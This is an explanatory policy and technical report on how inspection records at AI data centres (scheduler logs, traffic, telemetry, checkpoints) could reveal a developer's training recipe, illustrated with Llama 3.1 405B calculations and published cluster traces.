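# How job logs, cluster topology and hardware telemetry can reveal proprietary AI techniques

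## What inspectors would see and what developers want to protect

An AI data centre keeps detailed records. Scheduling software logs which jobs ran on which chips, network switches count the data passing through them, and the chips report their power draw and temperature. An inspector could use these records to check whether the company or state that runs the site (the operator) obeys a rule about AI development. But the records also contain clues to the operator's training recipe: the architecture and size of its models, the quantity of data, the batch size, the learning-rate schedule, the optimizer and the order of the training stages. Operators treat most of this as a trade secret. How much of it an inspector would learn depends on which records they see and in how much detail.

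Suppose a rule obliges operators to declare every training run above 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of a chip). An inspector arrives with one question: did this site run an undeclared training job above that limit? Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a paper that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) first published, give the sum that the inspector would need:

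$$\text{FLOP} = \text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{active seconds} \times \text{number of chips}$$

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak rate that the job achieves. Engineers usually count only the model's own calculations and call the result model FLOP utilisation, or MFU. If ten thousand chips that can each do 10^15 operations per second run for 90 days at 40% utilisation, they perform about 3 × 10^25 operations, three times the limit.

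### The records

| Record | What it holds | What it adds to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Serial numbers, chip types, rack positions | A ceiling on the arithmetic the site could have done |
| Scheduler log | Who ran which job, on how many chips, when, and how it ended | Chip count and active seconds, directly |
| Billing and usage records | Chip-hours per customer | A cross-check on the scheduler log |
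| Network layout | Which chips connect to which, and at what bandwidth | Whether enough chips could work on one model together |
| Traffic records | Size, timing and endpoints of messages, sometimes their contents | Whether many chips did work on one model together |
| Telemetry | Each chip's power, temperature, memory use and clock speed | An estimate of utilisation, and hints about the kind of work |
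| Facility power | Electricity use of the whole site over time | A check that does not rely on the operator's software |

On NVIDIA chips, telemetry comes through an interface called NVML. Traffic can be recorded inside the cluster or at its edge. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording it at the edge, on the link between the data centre and the outside world.

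An inspector would want more than one of these records because a dishonest operator would delete an undeclared job from the scheduler log. Hardware counts can also be faked. Avellar and Grunewald recount a 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly staged non-working replica servers, with serial-number stickers, in place of machines that had already gone to China. Because operators might cheat, inspectors have reason to want more records and more detailed ones, and the more detailed records are also more likely to hold trade secrets.

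An inspector can learn secrets without breaking any rules. The inspector assumed here follows the rules but learns all it can from what it sees, which cryptographers call being "honest but curious". It may bring engineers who have trained large models, and it can remember and combine pieces of information that are harmless alone but together reveal a secret (the mosaic effect). Chemical-weapons inspections already address this risk through managed access, which lets the host shield sensitive items.

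### How a large model trains on many chips

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in layers. Training adjusts them in steps. In each step, the chips pass a batch of text, cut into word fragments called tokens, through the layers to guess every next token (the forward pass). A formula scores the errors. The chips then work back through the layers to compute how a small change in each parameter would affect the score (the backward pass). The optimizer uses the results, called gradients, to adjust each parameter by an amount that depends on the learning rate. A large run repeats this many thousands of times with almost the same work in each step, which gives the run a steady rhythm called its iteration cadence.

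A large model does not fit on one chip, and one chip would take far too long anyway. Engineers divide the work in four main ways, the parallelism strategy:

- **Data parallelism.** Several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different parts of the batch. They combine their gradients before the parameters change, so a large exchange of data comes with every step.
- **Tensor parallelism.** Chips share the calculations inside a single layer. They have to swap partial results many times per step, and engineers therefore keep them on the fastest links, often within one server.
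- **Pipeline parallelism.** Each group of chips holds a different stretch of layers and hands its results to the next group, like stations on an assembly line.
- **Expert parallelism.** This one applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only some of the model's sub-networks. Different chips hold different experts, and tokens travel to whichever chip holds the right one.

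Large runs combine several kinds of parallelism. A job on 4,096 chips might use groups of 8 for tensor parallelism, 16 pipeline stages and 32 data-parallel copies (8 × 16 × 32 = 4,096). Other splits could give the same total, so the chip count in a log narrows the options but doesn't identify the split. The traffic pattern would narrow them further.

Two training practices affect the records. Engineers periodically save the model's full state as a checkpoint, which produces a burst of writes to storage. When a chip fails, the job typically stops and restarts from the last checkpoint, so the scheduler log shows a failed job followed by a near-identical one. Chips also often repeat part of the forward pass because storing its results would take too much memory. This recomputation means the chips perform more operations than the model strictly requires.

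Inference, the use of a finished model, needs only the forward pass. The parameters stay fixed, so there are no gradients to share, and the load tends to follow user demand. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate that efficient inference needs dozens to low hundreds of tightly connected chips, while large-scale training needs thousands. But in reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and then trains on the scores they receive, so a good part of a training job can look like inference.

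### What the operator would mind losing

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND, use "algorithmic insights" for techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Their definition takes in architectures, training algorithms and data strategies, methods that developers apply after the main training, and ways to run finished models better or more cheaply. It leaves out the weights and the raw data. They do not rank insights by sensitivity, but a rough order follows from asking how much work a rival could skip if it knew the item. From least to most sensitive:

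1. **Total compute.** It shows the scale of an effort and very little about the method. Outsiders already estimate it for many models.
2. **Model size and data quantity.** These show how the developer divided its compute between a bigger model and more text. For a mixture of experts there are two sizes, the total parameters and the smaller number active for each token.
3. **Parallelism strategy.** A good one raises utilisation and so saves money on every run. It is also fitted to a particular cluster, and a rival with other hardware would have to redo much of the tuning.
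4. **Architecture details.** The number and width of the layers, the number of experts and the design of the attention mechanism all carry over to other clusters.
5. **Hyperparameters and schedule.** Batch size, learning rate, the way both change during the run, and the order of the stages. Developers find good values through many expensive trial runs, and the whole list may fit on a page.

The top of this list is debatable. A new architecture as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would rank above any learning rate, and a setting that works for one model may be useless for its successor. Weights and source code would rank above all five items, but the records in the table do not contain them unless a traffic recorder copies the contents of messages as well as their size and timing.

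RAND researchers argue for treating such knowledge as a security matter, starting from the pace of progress. Across language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year from the same hardware. A state short of chips could make up part of the gap with stolen methods. A stolen method also improves every model the thief trains afterwards, whereas stolen weights provide only one model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues caution, however, that a method is of little use to someone without the compute, data and engineers to follow it.

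Their example is DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks after using far less training compute. This supports the claim that methods can substitute for chips, but it is weaker evidence about leaks, since they credit DeepSeek's success at least partly to algorithmic innovation. The widely quoted cost of $5.6 million covered only the final training run, and analysts estimate that the company spent well over $500 million on hardware.

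The size of the secrets bears most directly on inspections. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that many valuable insights can leave through low-bandwidth channels, such as a brief conversation, a glimpse of a screen or a short written description. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* also contrasts these insights with weights, which run to terabytes and can't be memorised or passed on by word of mouth. A cap on the volume of data that inspectors carry out would therefore protect weights rather well, but it would hardly protect hyperparameters, since a learning-rate schedule takes up a few hundred bytes.

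The RAND findings rest on the judgement of 20 experts consulted around a workshop in May 2025. The list of 44 ways to steal an insight includes eavesdropping and side-channel attacks (reading secrets from a computation's physical or timing effects), but the participants worried most about people, such as employees who talk too freely at a conference. The findings give good reason to think that small leaks can be damaging, but testing is needed to tell whether a job log or a power trace contains such a leak. An inspection also harms the operator only if it reveals something outsiders cannot already work out. The authors note that a model's outputs and response times may give away parts of its architecture, while some training tricks leave no visible sign.

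### What the main proposals would collect

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper without formal peer review, gives the most detailed plan for checking AI sites. It covers activity on the scale of thousands of high-end chips over several months and describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle catch a violation on its own. One uses security features inside the chips. Another uses network taps, which copy a random sample of the data moving between chips. A third uses analog sensors to measure power draw, temperature or electromagnetic emissions. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

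To detect an undeclared job, inspectors would estimate how much time and power the operator's declared jobs should take, then compare those estimates with sensor readings. Declared jobs that run unusually slowly, or chips that draw more power than the declared work needs, would suggest that something else was running too.

The operator's declarations of how it uses its chips would be the sensitive part, because they would include model weights, training data, usage data and training code. These would reveal the training recipe and much more. Baker and colleagues distinguish them from declarations of who owns which chips, which are much less useful to a competitor. They propose that only technology trusted by both sides read the declarations of use, for example a jointly secured computer cluster that takes in a great deal of data and outputs little more than a finding on compliance. A hostile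 manufacturer could hide espionage functions in the taps, so they propose joint vetting and physical limits on what the taps can transmit. Taps also fail if the traffic is encrypted and the operator withholds the key. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that much of this equipment does not exist yet.

Scher and Thiergart consider how to show that known chips are not part of a large training run, which is almost exactly the inspector's question. One of their answers is a "highly private" registry of training transcripts, containing the checkpoints, data, hyperparameters and random seeds needed to repeat each run. A mutually trusted data centre would re-run short segments and report only whether the declaration was correct. They doubt that such a data centre will be easy to build, and they compare the sensitivity of AI code in some possible futures to that of the location of nuclear weapons.

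Their alternatives require less information. An inspector might be able to tell training from inference by power draw, chip utilisation and bandwidth alone, but a state could disguise training by running it, say, 20% slower, a delay it could tolerate. To make the disguise harder, an inspector could read the code once, confirm that the chips are running inference, record their power draw as a baseline, and then monitor only the power. It is unclear whether an operator should prefer this, because reading the inference code even once would reveal the architecture, though not the learning-rate schedule.

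Restricting the hardware seems to be the option that best protects trade secrets. Engineers would divide the chips into pods of, for example, 128, with outside links fast enough to carry inference tokens but too slow to carry training gradients. Inspectors would check cables and cameras without ever seeing code. However, the limits might hamper permitted work with images and video, and advances in training across distant sites could make them ineffective.

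Both reports run into the same trade-off between verification and secrecy. Baker and colleagues judge that classifying workloads from power draw and similar high-level readings is too coarse to fully meet any of their verification goals. Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors could read the code today, without new technology, if operators let them. Even full declarations leave some uncertainty. Recomputation, for example, makes chips do more arithmetic than a declared job strictly needs, and an operator might hide illicit work in the difference.

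### Who can see the records today

Cloud providers hold allocation logs, billing records and usage data for the customers who rent their chips. A developer that rents chips has therefore already exposed some of the information in the table above to another company, sometimes one that trains its own models.

Regulators see less. The most closely concerned American agency is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls on AI chips. Avellar and Grunewald describe the position as of July 2026. On-site inspection is an established practice, and they would have companies submit documents beforehand, including a list of serial numbers and a facility layout or rack map. General record-keeping rules do not cover inventory logs, although data centres with "validated end user" status must keep such logs and report twice a year. The export rules do not directly regulate cloud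 access, but a bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over it.

Independent auditors have no official standing in this system because no scheme exists to accredit them. If one did, Avellar and Grunewald would add audits in which cloud providers report each customer's total FLOP twice a year, supported by billing and utilisation records. They rate these audits "relatively invasive", a grade that by their definition excludes continuing access to proprietary operational data. The grade fits the FLOP totals, but it fits the supporting records only if those contain little about the customer's methods.

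Evaluators inside AI laboratories might also see this information. Baker and colleagues mention a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined ran confidential safety evaluations, but such evaluations test a model and don't require access to the cluster's logs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) goes much further and proposes full-time auditors at high-risk organisations, modelled on the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. It also proposes that an AI system screen code, experiment logs and research documents, and pass on only what is relevant to compliance.

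International inspection of AI sites remains a proposal. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* treats AI treaties as something that may be needed in future. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", but this only means that inspection is feasible. The survey also cites an earlier framework that considered the most demanding audits not yet feasible, as they would involve short-notice visits and continuous monitoring for deception.

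There are no such inspections to study, so any estimate of how much the records leak has to rest on other evidence, which varies widely in kind and strength. A chip count, a duration and a guess about utilisation are enough to calculate a bound on a model's size. Published logs from working clusters show what such files contain, but their owners usually anonymised them first, so they may understate what an inspector could learn from the originals. The diaries that engineers keep during training contain far more, but the only ones available come from teams that were willing to publish. A laboratory attack can prove that a signal carries a secret under conditions the attacker chose, but the same signal might not be readable in a hall of ten thousand busy chips. Studies of power monitoring mostly measure how well a monitor distinguishes one kind of work from another, and they don't establish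 whether it would also reveal the batch size. Past inspections of chemical plants and weapons sites are the best guide to how hosts and inspectors behave, though the secrets at those sites were of a different kind.

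## What can be calculated from compute, time and message sizes

A few simple formulas give the compute needed to train a language model. Engineers planning a run pick a model and a quantity of text, then use the formulas to work out how many chips they need and for how long. An inspector can use the same formulas to work backwards from the chips and the time to the model. This requires only a few numbers from the records and some assumptions about how the operator works.

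Llama 3.1 405B is a good test case because Meta published nearly all the relevant figures in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), so the calculations can be checked against them. The model is dense, so every token passes through all of its 405 billion parameters. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens with up to 16,384 NVIDIA H100 chips, each of which achieved about 400 teraFLOP/s (400 trillion operations per second).

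### Total compute

The sum from the previous section can be written as

$$C = n \times P \times u \times t$$

where $C$ is the total compute, $n$ the number of chips, $P$ the peak rate of one chip, $u$ the utilisation and $t$ the active time in seconds. Scheduler logs and bills both give the number of chips multiplied by the time, in chip-hours. *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023), a survey since updated to cover newer models, lists 30.84 million chip-hours for the 405B model. At 400 teraFLOP/s per chip, that comes to

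$$30.84 \times 10^6 \times 3{,}600 \times 4 \times 10^{14} \approx 4.4 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

An inspector who did not know the achieved rate would start from the chip's peak rate. The H100's peak is 989 teraFLOP/s in BF16, the 16-bit number format that Meta used, according to NVIDIA's benchmarking guide for this model. Meta's 400 teraFLOP/s is therefore about 40% utilisation.

The total also depends on the model and its data. For a dense model with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens,

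$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass takes about four more operations, because the chips have to work out how the error depends on both the parameters and the intermediate results. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter per token. For Llama, 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the same total that Meta reports. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper about multilingual training data, calls this rule the standard approximation and applies it to about a dozen open models.

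The figure from chip-hours is 17% higher than the one from the rule. Part of the gap probably arises because the rule leaves out the comparisons between tokens in the attention mechanism. NVIDIA counts 2.17 × 10^16 operations for one sequence of 8,192 tokens, about 9% more than the rule gives. Crashes and restarts could explain the rest. Meta reports only that more than 90% of the elapsed time went into useful training, so they may have used several percent of the chip-hours. The chip-hours may also include some work after the main training. Both figures are far above 10^25 FLOP, so the gap wouldn't matter to an inspector enforcing that limit.

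Because the rule leaves out attention, its error grows as sequences get longer. Near the end of training, Meta raised the sequence length in stages to 131,072 tokens, sixteen times the usual length. At that length, attention would take more operations than everything the rule includes, if counted the same way. But Meta used only about 800 billion of the 15.6 trillion training tokens while extending the sequence length, so the total number of operations hardly changes.

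### Parameters or tokens

Compute alone determines only the product of parameters and tokens. For Llama that product is about 6.3 × 10^24, and any pair of numbers that multiplies to it would fit the chip-hours equally well. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists training compute for DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla that differs by only 3%. Yet Gopher has 280 billion parameters and saw 325 billion tokens, while Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and saw 1.34 trillion tokens. An inspector with only the chip-hours could not have detected this change in approach, which was the most valuable thing to know about the two runs.

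To get further, the inspector has to guess the number of tokens per parameter, $r$. Since $D = rN$, the size of the model is

$$N = \sqrt{\frac{C}{6r}}$$

If $r$, the number of tokens per parameter, lies between 20 and 200, a run of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP produced a dense model with about 180 to 560 billion parameters. Llama actually has 405 billion parameters and an $r$ of 38.5. Because the estimated size varies with the inverse square root of $r$, a tenfold uncertainty about the ratio becomes only a threefold uncertainty about the size.

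A good guess about how the operator chose the model's size would narrow the range much further. Meta chose the size of its flagship model by training many small models, using at most 10^22 FLOP each, and extrapolating to find the best way to divide its compute between parameters and training tokens. The extrapolation gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, and Meta settled on 405 billion parameters. A rival who knew only the total compute budget and had run similar experiments on similar data might have predicted the size quite closely.

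This works only if the operator wanted the best model for its training compute. Many developers want a model that is cheap to run, so they train a small one for far longer. *UberWeb* lists Qwen3-8B with 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, or 4,500 tokens per parameter. An inspector who assumed a ratio between 20 and 200 would estimate 38 to 120 billion parameters, at least four times too many. Gopher falls below that range, with just over one token per parameter.

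One extra record removes the ambiguity for a dense model: the size of a checkpoint.

$$\text{checkpoint size} \approx N \times \text{bytes per parameter}$$

A file with only the finished weights usually takes two bytes per parameter, or 810 gigabytes for Llama. A full training checkpoint also contains the optimizer's running values. With AdamW, which Meta used, the total is typically 12 to 16 bytes per parameter, or roughly 5 to 6.5 terabytes. The inspector needs to know which kind of file it is, and the compute can help determine this. An inspector who mistook a 6-terabyte training checkpoint for bare weights would infer 3 trillion parameters and, from the compute, about 2 trillion training tokens. Less than one token per parameter would be unusual for a modern dense model, so the inspector would have reason to recheck the file type.

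The inspector also needs the total size of the checkpoint. Meta reports that each chip saved between 1 megabyte and 4 gigabytes, so the total for 16,384 chips is at most about 66 terabytes, which reveals very little about the model's size. A storage bill or a log of total writes would reveal much more.

File sizes can also reveal something about the layers. Hugging Face, where Meta distributes the model, shows the size of each weight file even to visitors who don't yet have permission to download it. After the first two files, the sizes repeat in a cycle of 4.63, 4.63 and 3.49 gigabytes, a total of 12.75. Based on Meta's published dimensions, one layer has about 3.19 billion parameters, or 6.38 gigabytes at two bytes each, so each cycle holds two layers. Someone with only the list of file sizes could reasonably suspect that a cycle holds a whole number of layers, but would not know that the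 number is two.

Once the number of parameters is known, dividing the training compute by six times that number gives an estimate of the number of training tokens. Any error in the compute estimate carries over to the token estimate. For example, dividing the chip-hour estimate of 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP by 6 × 405 billion gives 18 trillion tokens, whereas Meta used 15.6 trillion.

### Step time and batch size

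If a batch contains $B$ tokens, each training step takes

$$T \approx \frac{6 \times N \times B}{n \times P \times u}$$

seconds. For Llama, with 16 million tokens per batch, the numerator is 3.9 × 10^19 operations and the cluster performs 6.6 × 10^18 per second. The result is about six seconds. An inspector who could measure this rhythm, perhaps from power readings (a later section looks at whether this is practical), could solve the formula for $B$.

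Step time gives only the product of the parameter count and the batch size in tokens, so a smaller model with a proportionally larger batch would have the same step time. Once an inspector learns the model's size from a checkpoint, they can calculate the batch size.

Changes in the batch size would also show in the step time. Meta started with 4 million tokens per batch, doubled this to 8 million after 252 million tokens, and doubled it again to 16 million after 2.87 trillion. On the same number of chips, the second doubling would lengthen the step from about three seconds to six. A change in the number of chips has a similar effect, so the inspector would also need the scheduler log to tell the two apart. With 16 million tokens per batch, the formula gives a step of eleven seconds for the 8,192-chip configuration that Meta also lists.

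Batch size and chip count together say a lot about the parallelism strategy. Chu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Llama 3 Training with Efficient Parallelism Strategies*, explain how Meta's engineers arrived at theirs, and an inspector could follow most of the reasoning:

1. A batch of 16 million tokens contains 2,048 sequences of 8,192 tokens.
2. Suppose that each layer is split over $a$ chips (tensor parallelism) and the layers form $p$ pipeline stages. Then each copy of the model occupies $a \times p$ chips, and the cluster holds 16,384 / ($a \times p$) copies.
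3. Each copy therefore gets $a \times p / 8$ sequences per step.
4. A pipeline wastes a lot of time unless it has at least as many sequences to work on as it has stages. So $a \times p / 8$ must be at least $p$, which means that $a$ must be at least 8.
5. Tensor parallelism needs the fast links inside a server, and Meta's servers have eight chips each. So $a$ should be no more than 8.

That leaves 8 as the only sensible value. Meta then chose 16 pipeline stages so that the model would fit in memory, which gave 128 copies of the model. When the sequences grew to 131,072 tokens, a batch of the same size held only 128 of them. For the same kind of reason, Meta split each sequence over 16 chips, a method called context parallelism, and cut the number of copies to 8.

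If a run is well tuned and its hardware is known, an operator that reveals the chip count, batch size and sequence length also reveals much of its parallelism strategy, even when it removes the strategy from every record.

The architecture can also depend on the layout. Chu and colleagues write that the model originally had 128 layers, or eight for each of the 16 pipeline stages. The first stage was short of memory and the last had too much work, so the engineers removed one layer from each, leaving 126. Someone who knew there were 16 stages could reasonably have guessed that the number of layers was close to a multiple of 16.

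### Message sizes

The messages between chips carry information about the shape of the model. For the results that pass between two pipeline stages, Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, give the number of values in each transfer, so the size in bytes is

$$M = b \times s \times h \times q$$

Here $b$ is the micro-batch size, the number of sequences that pass through the pipeline together; $s$ is the sequence length in tokens; $h$ is the hidden width, the number of values that represent each token between layers; and $q$ is the number of bytes per value.

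Meta's layout implies a micro-batch of one sequence, since each copy of the model gets 16 sequences per step and needs enough micro-batches to keep 16 stages busy. With sequences of 8,192 tokens, a hidden width of 16,384 and two bytes per value, one transfer is about 268 megabytes. An inspector who saw this transfer could recover the hidden width exactly by dividing the transfer's size in bytes by 8,192 tokens and 2 bytes per value.

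An inspector who wrongly assumed a micro-batch of two would calculate a width of 8,192, which would look plausible because Meta's 70-billion-parameter model has that width. Small measurement errors would matter little. The three Llama 3 models in Meta's paper have widths of 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384, and anyone who expects such round numbers can correct a reading that is 10% off.

The transfer in the formula may cross the network in pieces. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) reports that NVIDIA's standard communication library cut Meta's pipeline transfers into chunks of 128 to 512 kilobytes. An inspector would have to add up at least five hundred chunks to recover one 268-megabyte transfer. The eight chips that share a layer may also each send one eighth of the result. Whether an observer of real traffic can reassemble the pieces has to be measured,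 and a later section covers this.

The hidden width leads on to the number of layers. A standard transformer layer has about $12h^2$ parameters, of which four twelfths are in the attention mechanism and the rest in the feed-forward part that follows it. So

$$\text{layers} \approx \frac{N}{12h^2}$$

The rule correctly gives 126 layers for the 405B model, but it overestimates the smaller models, giving 87 layers for the 70B model, which has 80, and 40 for the 8B model, which has 32. Small models have a larger share of their parameters in the tables that translate between tokens and numbers, and Meta also varied the proportions of the layers. The estimate is good enough to describe a model's general shape, but a rival who wanted to copy the model would still have to experiment.

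Data parallelism adds the exchange of gradients between copies of the model. Chu and colleagues write that it happened once per step in Meta's run, and its volume depends on the parameters that each chip holds:

$$G \approx \frac{N}{a \times p} \times \text{bytes per gradient}$$

In Meta's layout, each chip holds 405 billion / 128, or about 3.2 billion parameters. Meta exchanged its gradients as 32-bit numbers, which take four bytes each, so every chip would send nearly 13 gigabytes of gradients per step. An inspector who knew this volume could divide it by four and multiply by 128 to get the size of the model without seeing a checkpoint. Assuming two bytes instead of four would give 810 billion parameters. Gradient traffic does not depend on the batch size, so an inspector can use it to separate the model's size from the batch size, which they can't do from the step time.

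### Where the formulas fail

These calculations are unusually easy for Llama 3.1 405B because Meta used a dense model to keep training stable, did most of the arithmetic in a single number format, and didn't need to recompute activations for sequences of 8,192 tokens. Other runs differ in at least one of these ways.

**Mixture of experts.** For these models, $N$ in the compute formula must be the number of active parameters, as in *UberWeb*, but a checkpoint contains all the parameters. A hypothetical model with 1 trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active for each token, needs 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 20 trillion tokens. An inspector who read the total from a checkpoint and assumed a dense model would conclude that the operator had used only 1 trillion tokens, or one per parameter. This is so unlikely that the inspector would have reason to suspect a mixture of experts, but would need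 a token count or some other clue to work out how many parameters were active.

**Recomputation.** Chips that repeat the whole forward pass perform eight operations per parameter and token instead of six. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) quotes a Megatron-LM formula for training time that uses the factor of eight. If the inspector measured the arithmetic these chips performed and divided it by six, the product of parameters and tokens would come out a third too high. Recomputation can also inflate published utilisation figures. Narayanan and colleagues report 52% of peak for a model with a trillion parameters, but this appears to include the repeated work. Without it, the figure would be about 39%.

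**Low-precision arithmetic.** NVIDIA lists the H100's peak speed as 1,979 teraFLOP/s for 8-bit numbers, twice the figure for BF16. At 40% utilisation, the chip-hours of the Llama run could therefore represent 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP in BF16 or 8.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 8-bit numbers. The number format also changes the size of checkpoints and messages. A pipeline transfer in 8-bit numbers would be half as large as one in 16-bit numbers, so an inspector who assumed 16-bit numbers would estimate half the true hidden width.

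If the operator is competent, not knowing the utilisation matters much less than not knowing the number of tokens per parameter. Meta achieved between 38% and 43% utilisation in the configurations it lists for its 405B model, and *Efficient Parallelization Layouts* calculates 49% for the original 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Over that range, the estimate of compute varies by a factor of about 1.3 and the estimate of model size by less than 1.2. Utilisation could be much lower in a badly tuned run, since Narayanan and colleagues found that poor combinations of tensor and pipeline parallelism could halve the speed.

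An inspector could use a simulator to inform their guess at the utilisation. *RAPID-LLM* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source simulator that predicts how long a given model will take on given hardware. Its average error was 10.0% over 124 test cases, which included dense and mixture-of-experts training as well as inference. It was built to explore designs for future clusters, but an inspector could run it on thousands of possible models and keep those whose predicted step time matched the observed one. With an error of 10%, many would probably match, so the simulator would be most useful for ruling models out.

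**Generation mixed with training.** When a run includes generation as well as training, $C / 6$ no longer gives a useful product of parameters and tokens. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six. After the main training, Meta had its model write between 10 and 30 answers to each prompt and kept the best one for further training. With 10 answers of similar length, the chips perform 20 operations per parameter for generation and 6 for training, or 26 for every token the model trains on once. With 30 answers, the figure is 66. In reinforcement learning, the ratio of generated to trained tokens also depends on the method, and an operator might want to hide that ratio. Generation also tends to run at much lower utilisation, but an inspector can still use chip-hours to put a ceiling on the run's compute.

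Recent sources suggest that at least the first two of these complications are now ordinary. Meta avoided mixture of experts in Llama 3, but by November 2025 Si and colleagues were describing communication software for Llama 4 that had to handle the traffic between experts. Karfakis and colleagues include both mixture of experts and recomputation among the features a simulator should support. This evidence doesn't show what share of large runs use these techniques. Still, an inspector in 2026 should expect the simple dense formula to fail quite often. Getting the precision that the Llama example suggests would then require more records or a better guess about the method.

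Calculations from compute, time and message sizes can reveal a setting only if it changes how much work the chips do, how much they store or how much they send. Most of the learning-rate schedule and the data mix therefore can't be calculated, however good the records are. Meta, for example, raised the learning rate over the first 8,000 steps to a peak of 8 × 10^-5 and then lowered it along a cosine curve. About half of its training text was general knowledge, a quarter was mathematics and reasoning, 17% was code and 8% was multilingual. None of these choices appears in the formulas, because a run with half the learning rate or twice as much code would need the same number of operations, take the same time and send the same messages. The size of the model, its general shape and the batch size do affect these quantities, so the calculations can reveal them.

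| Record | Quantity recovered | Assumption needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | Total compute | Utilisation and number format |
| Total compute | Parameters × tokens | Dense model, little generation, no recomputation in the count |
| Total compute alone | Rough number of parameters | Tokens per parameter |
| Checkpoint size | Total parameters | Bytes per parameter, and whether the file includes the optimizer's values |
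| Checkpoint size and total compute | Number of training tokens | Dense model, or a known share of active parameters |
| Step time, chip count and number of parameters | Tokens per batch | Utilisation and number format |
| Chip count, batch size and sequence length | Much of the parallelism strategy | A well-tuned run and a known number of chips per server |
| Size of one pipeline transfer | Hidden width | Micro-batch, sequence length, bytes per value, and a way to reassemble the chunks |
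| Hidden width and number of parameters | Approximate number of layers | Dense model with ordinary layer proportions |
| Gradient traffic per chip and step | Parameters held on each chip | Bytes per gradient, and one exchange per step |

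## Scheduler logs and published cluster traces

A scheduler log holds the chip counts and times used in the compute formulas, along with names, statuses and other details that the formulas don't use. Several companies have published their own cluster logs, mostly to help researchers design better schedulers, and these cluster traces can be used to test what an inspector could learn. The public versions are edited, but the researchers who wrote about them usually had fuller records, so comparing their papers with the public files gives some idea of what the owners held back.

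### What each field discloses

Shanghai AI Lab's *AcmeTrace* is a public trace from two clusters the lab used to develop language models. In one record, from 17 May 2023, user "uf794" requested 64 chips on eight servers, and the job failed after eight seconds. In another, about 28 minutes later, the same user requested 64 chips again, then cancelled the job after 70 seconds. The records contain no job name or settings, but they look very much like an engineer struggling to get a new configuration to start.

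An unedited log can hold more fields than this:

| Field | What an inspector could learn from it |
|---|---|
| User | Which jobs belong together, and how many people work on a project |
| Job name | Often the model, the training stage or the experiment |
| Command line | The training script, and either its settings or the location of the file that holds them |
| Chip count | The scale of the job, and a shorter list of possible parallelism strategies |
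| Start and end | Active time and, with the chip count, total compute |
| Exit status | Whether the job finished or crashed, or a user stopped it |
| Node list | Which servers ran the job, and so which telemetry belongs to it |
| Retries | How often the job failed, and which records form one long run |

How much a job name reveals depends on the engineer. Purdue University's *FRESCO Repository Description* defines it as a descriptive label that the user chooses, so one engineer might write "test2" and another might include the model size and learning rate. Replacing the name with a code hides this text but still shows which jobs share a name. Purdue University's *FRESCO Job Failure and Performance Data Repository* has included coded names since June 2023 so that researchers can study repeated runs of the same program. An inspector could use such codes to count the trial runs that came before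 a large one.

The node list matters mainly because it links a job to other records. For example, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's code for reading Philly, a Microsoft trace, needs only a few lines to look up how busy a job's servers were from the server addresses in its record.

### The Acme study

*Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024), the study behind AcmeTrace, covers two clusters in Acme, the data centre of Shanghai AI Laboratory, from March to August 2023. The laboratory used the clusters' 4,704 NVIDIA A100 chips to develop models with between 7 billion and more than 123 billion parameters. One cluster, Seren, ran 664,000 jobs that used AI chips, with an average of 5.7 chips per job. The other, Kalos, ran 20,000 such jobs, with an average of 26.8 chips.

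The researchers combined four kinds of record:

- the scheduler database, with each job's times, final status, requested resources and working directory
- hardware readings every 15 seconds, including power, memory use and network traffic
- the text that jobs printed as they ran, including error messages
- for a few jobs, performance measurements every millisecond

The median job ran for two minutes. In Kalos, evaluations, which test a model on a set of questions, made up 92.9% of jobs but used 0.8% of the chip time. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, made up 3.2% of jobs and used 94.0% of the chip time. An inspector who only wanted to find large training runs could therefore ignore nearly all the jobs in the log.

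The small jobs could still reveal the operator's methods. The laboratory evaluated every checkpoint during pretraining on around 60 datasets and typically submitted the evaluations in batches. A burst of small jobs would show when a new checkpoint was ready, and the number of jobs would suggest how many tests the team relied on. The researchers also used job names and the division that submitted each job to sort jobs into stages, such as pretraining, fine-tuning and evaluation. An inspector with the same fields could recover the order of the stages, which is part of the training recipe.

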